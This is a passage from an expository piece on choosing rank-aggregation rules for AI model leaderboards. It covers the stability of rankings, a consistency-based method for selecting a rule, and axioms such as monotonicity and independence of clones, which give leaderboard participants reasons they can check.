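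This kind of stability is also different from statistical significance. A lead of 51,000 to 49,000 is more than six standard errors from a tie, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but removing 2,001 of the leader's votes reverses it. To check the effect of random variation in the running example, one can redraw the votes at the same win rates, with 110 per pair. In these redraws, a stays first under Copeland about 96% of the time, while b stays first under Borda and Bradley–Terry about 83% of the time.

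Berker, Armstrong and colleagues use stability to choose between rules. Their method, *Aggregation by Consistency*, starts with a list of acceptable rules and splits the judges into two groups at random. It applies each rule to each group separately, counts the pairs that the two rankings order differently, and picks the rule with the least disagreement on average. A tie counts as half a disagreement, so a rule can't be picked just because it ranks everything equal. In experiments on data from known noise models, the method picked the maximum-likelihood rule when it could.

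This combines the two approaches well, but the result depends heavily on which rules count as acceptable. Berker and colleagues require anonymity and neutrality. Reverse Borda, which ranks the worst model first, satisfies both and is exactly as stable as Borda. An evaluator must therefore also require at least monotonicity or Pareto efficiency.

### Reasons that an estimator doesn't give

Defenders of axioms can also reply that a leaderboard not only measures models but also influences which ones companies build and customers buy, so the people affected can reasonably ask why a particular rule decides the order. Suppose the maker of model a asks why model b is first when most judges prefer a to b. The site could answer that b has the higher strength in the best fit of a statistical model. That is true, but it gives the maker no reason to accept the result, especially if the statistical model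 fits the votes poorly.

The maker can understand, check and dispute a reason such as "We give every opponent equal weight, and b has the better average." Lanctot and colleagues argued in 2023 that choosing a rule for its stated properties forces evaluators to say which trade-offs they are making. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues add that a formal justification for the chosen rule makes it harder for a powerful participant to get the rules changed in its favour. Judges are owed reasons too, and under monotonicity they can be told that a vote for an answer will not count against the model that wrote it.

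Developers also respond to the scoring rule when they decide which models to enter and what to train for, so the data depend partly on the rule. An estimator that is excellent for votes nobody has tried to influence may still reward a developer for entering five copies of a model. Independence of clones directly addresses this problem, which the usual noise models leave out.

Accuracy still matters despite this reply. A developer who loses first place because of two odd votes will find little comfort in the rule's neutrality. Different axioms can also support different sides, since the maker of a can appeal to Condorcet consistency and the maker of b to reinforcement. But fitting one strength per model doesn't avoid choosing between axioms. It lets b's record against c affect the comparison between a and b, and the maker of a can reasonably ask for a justification.
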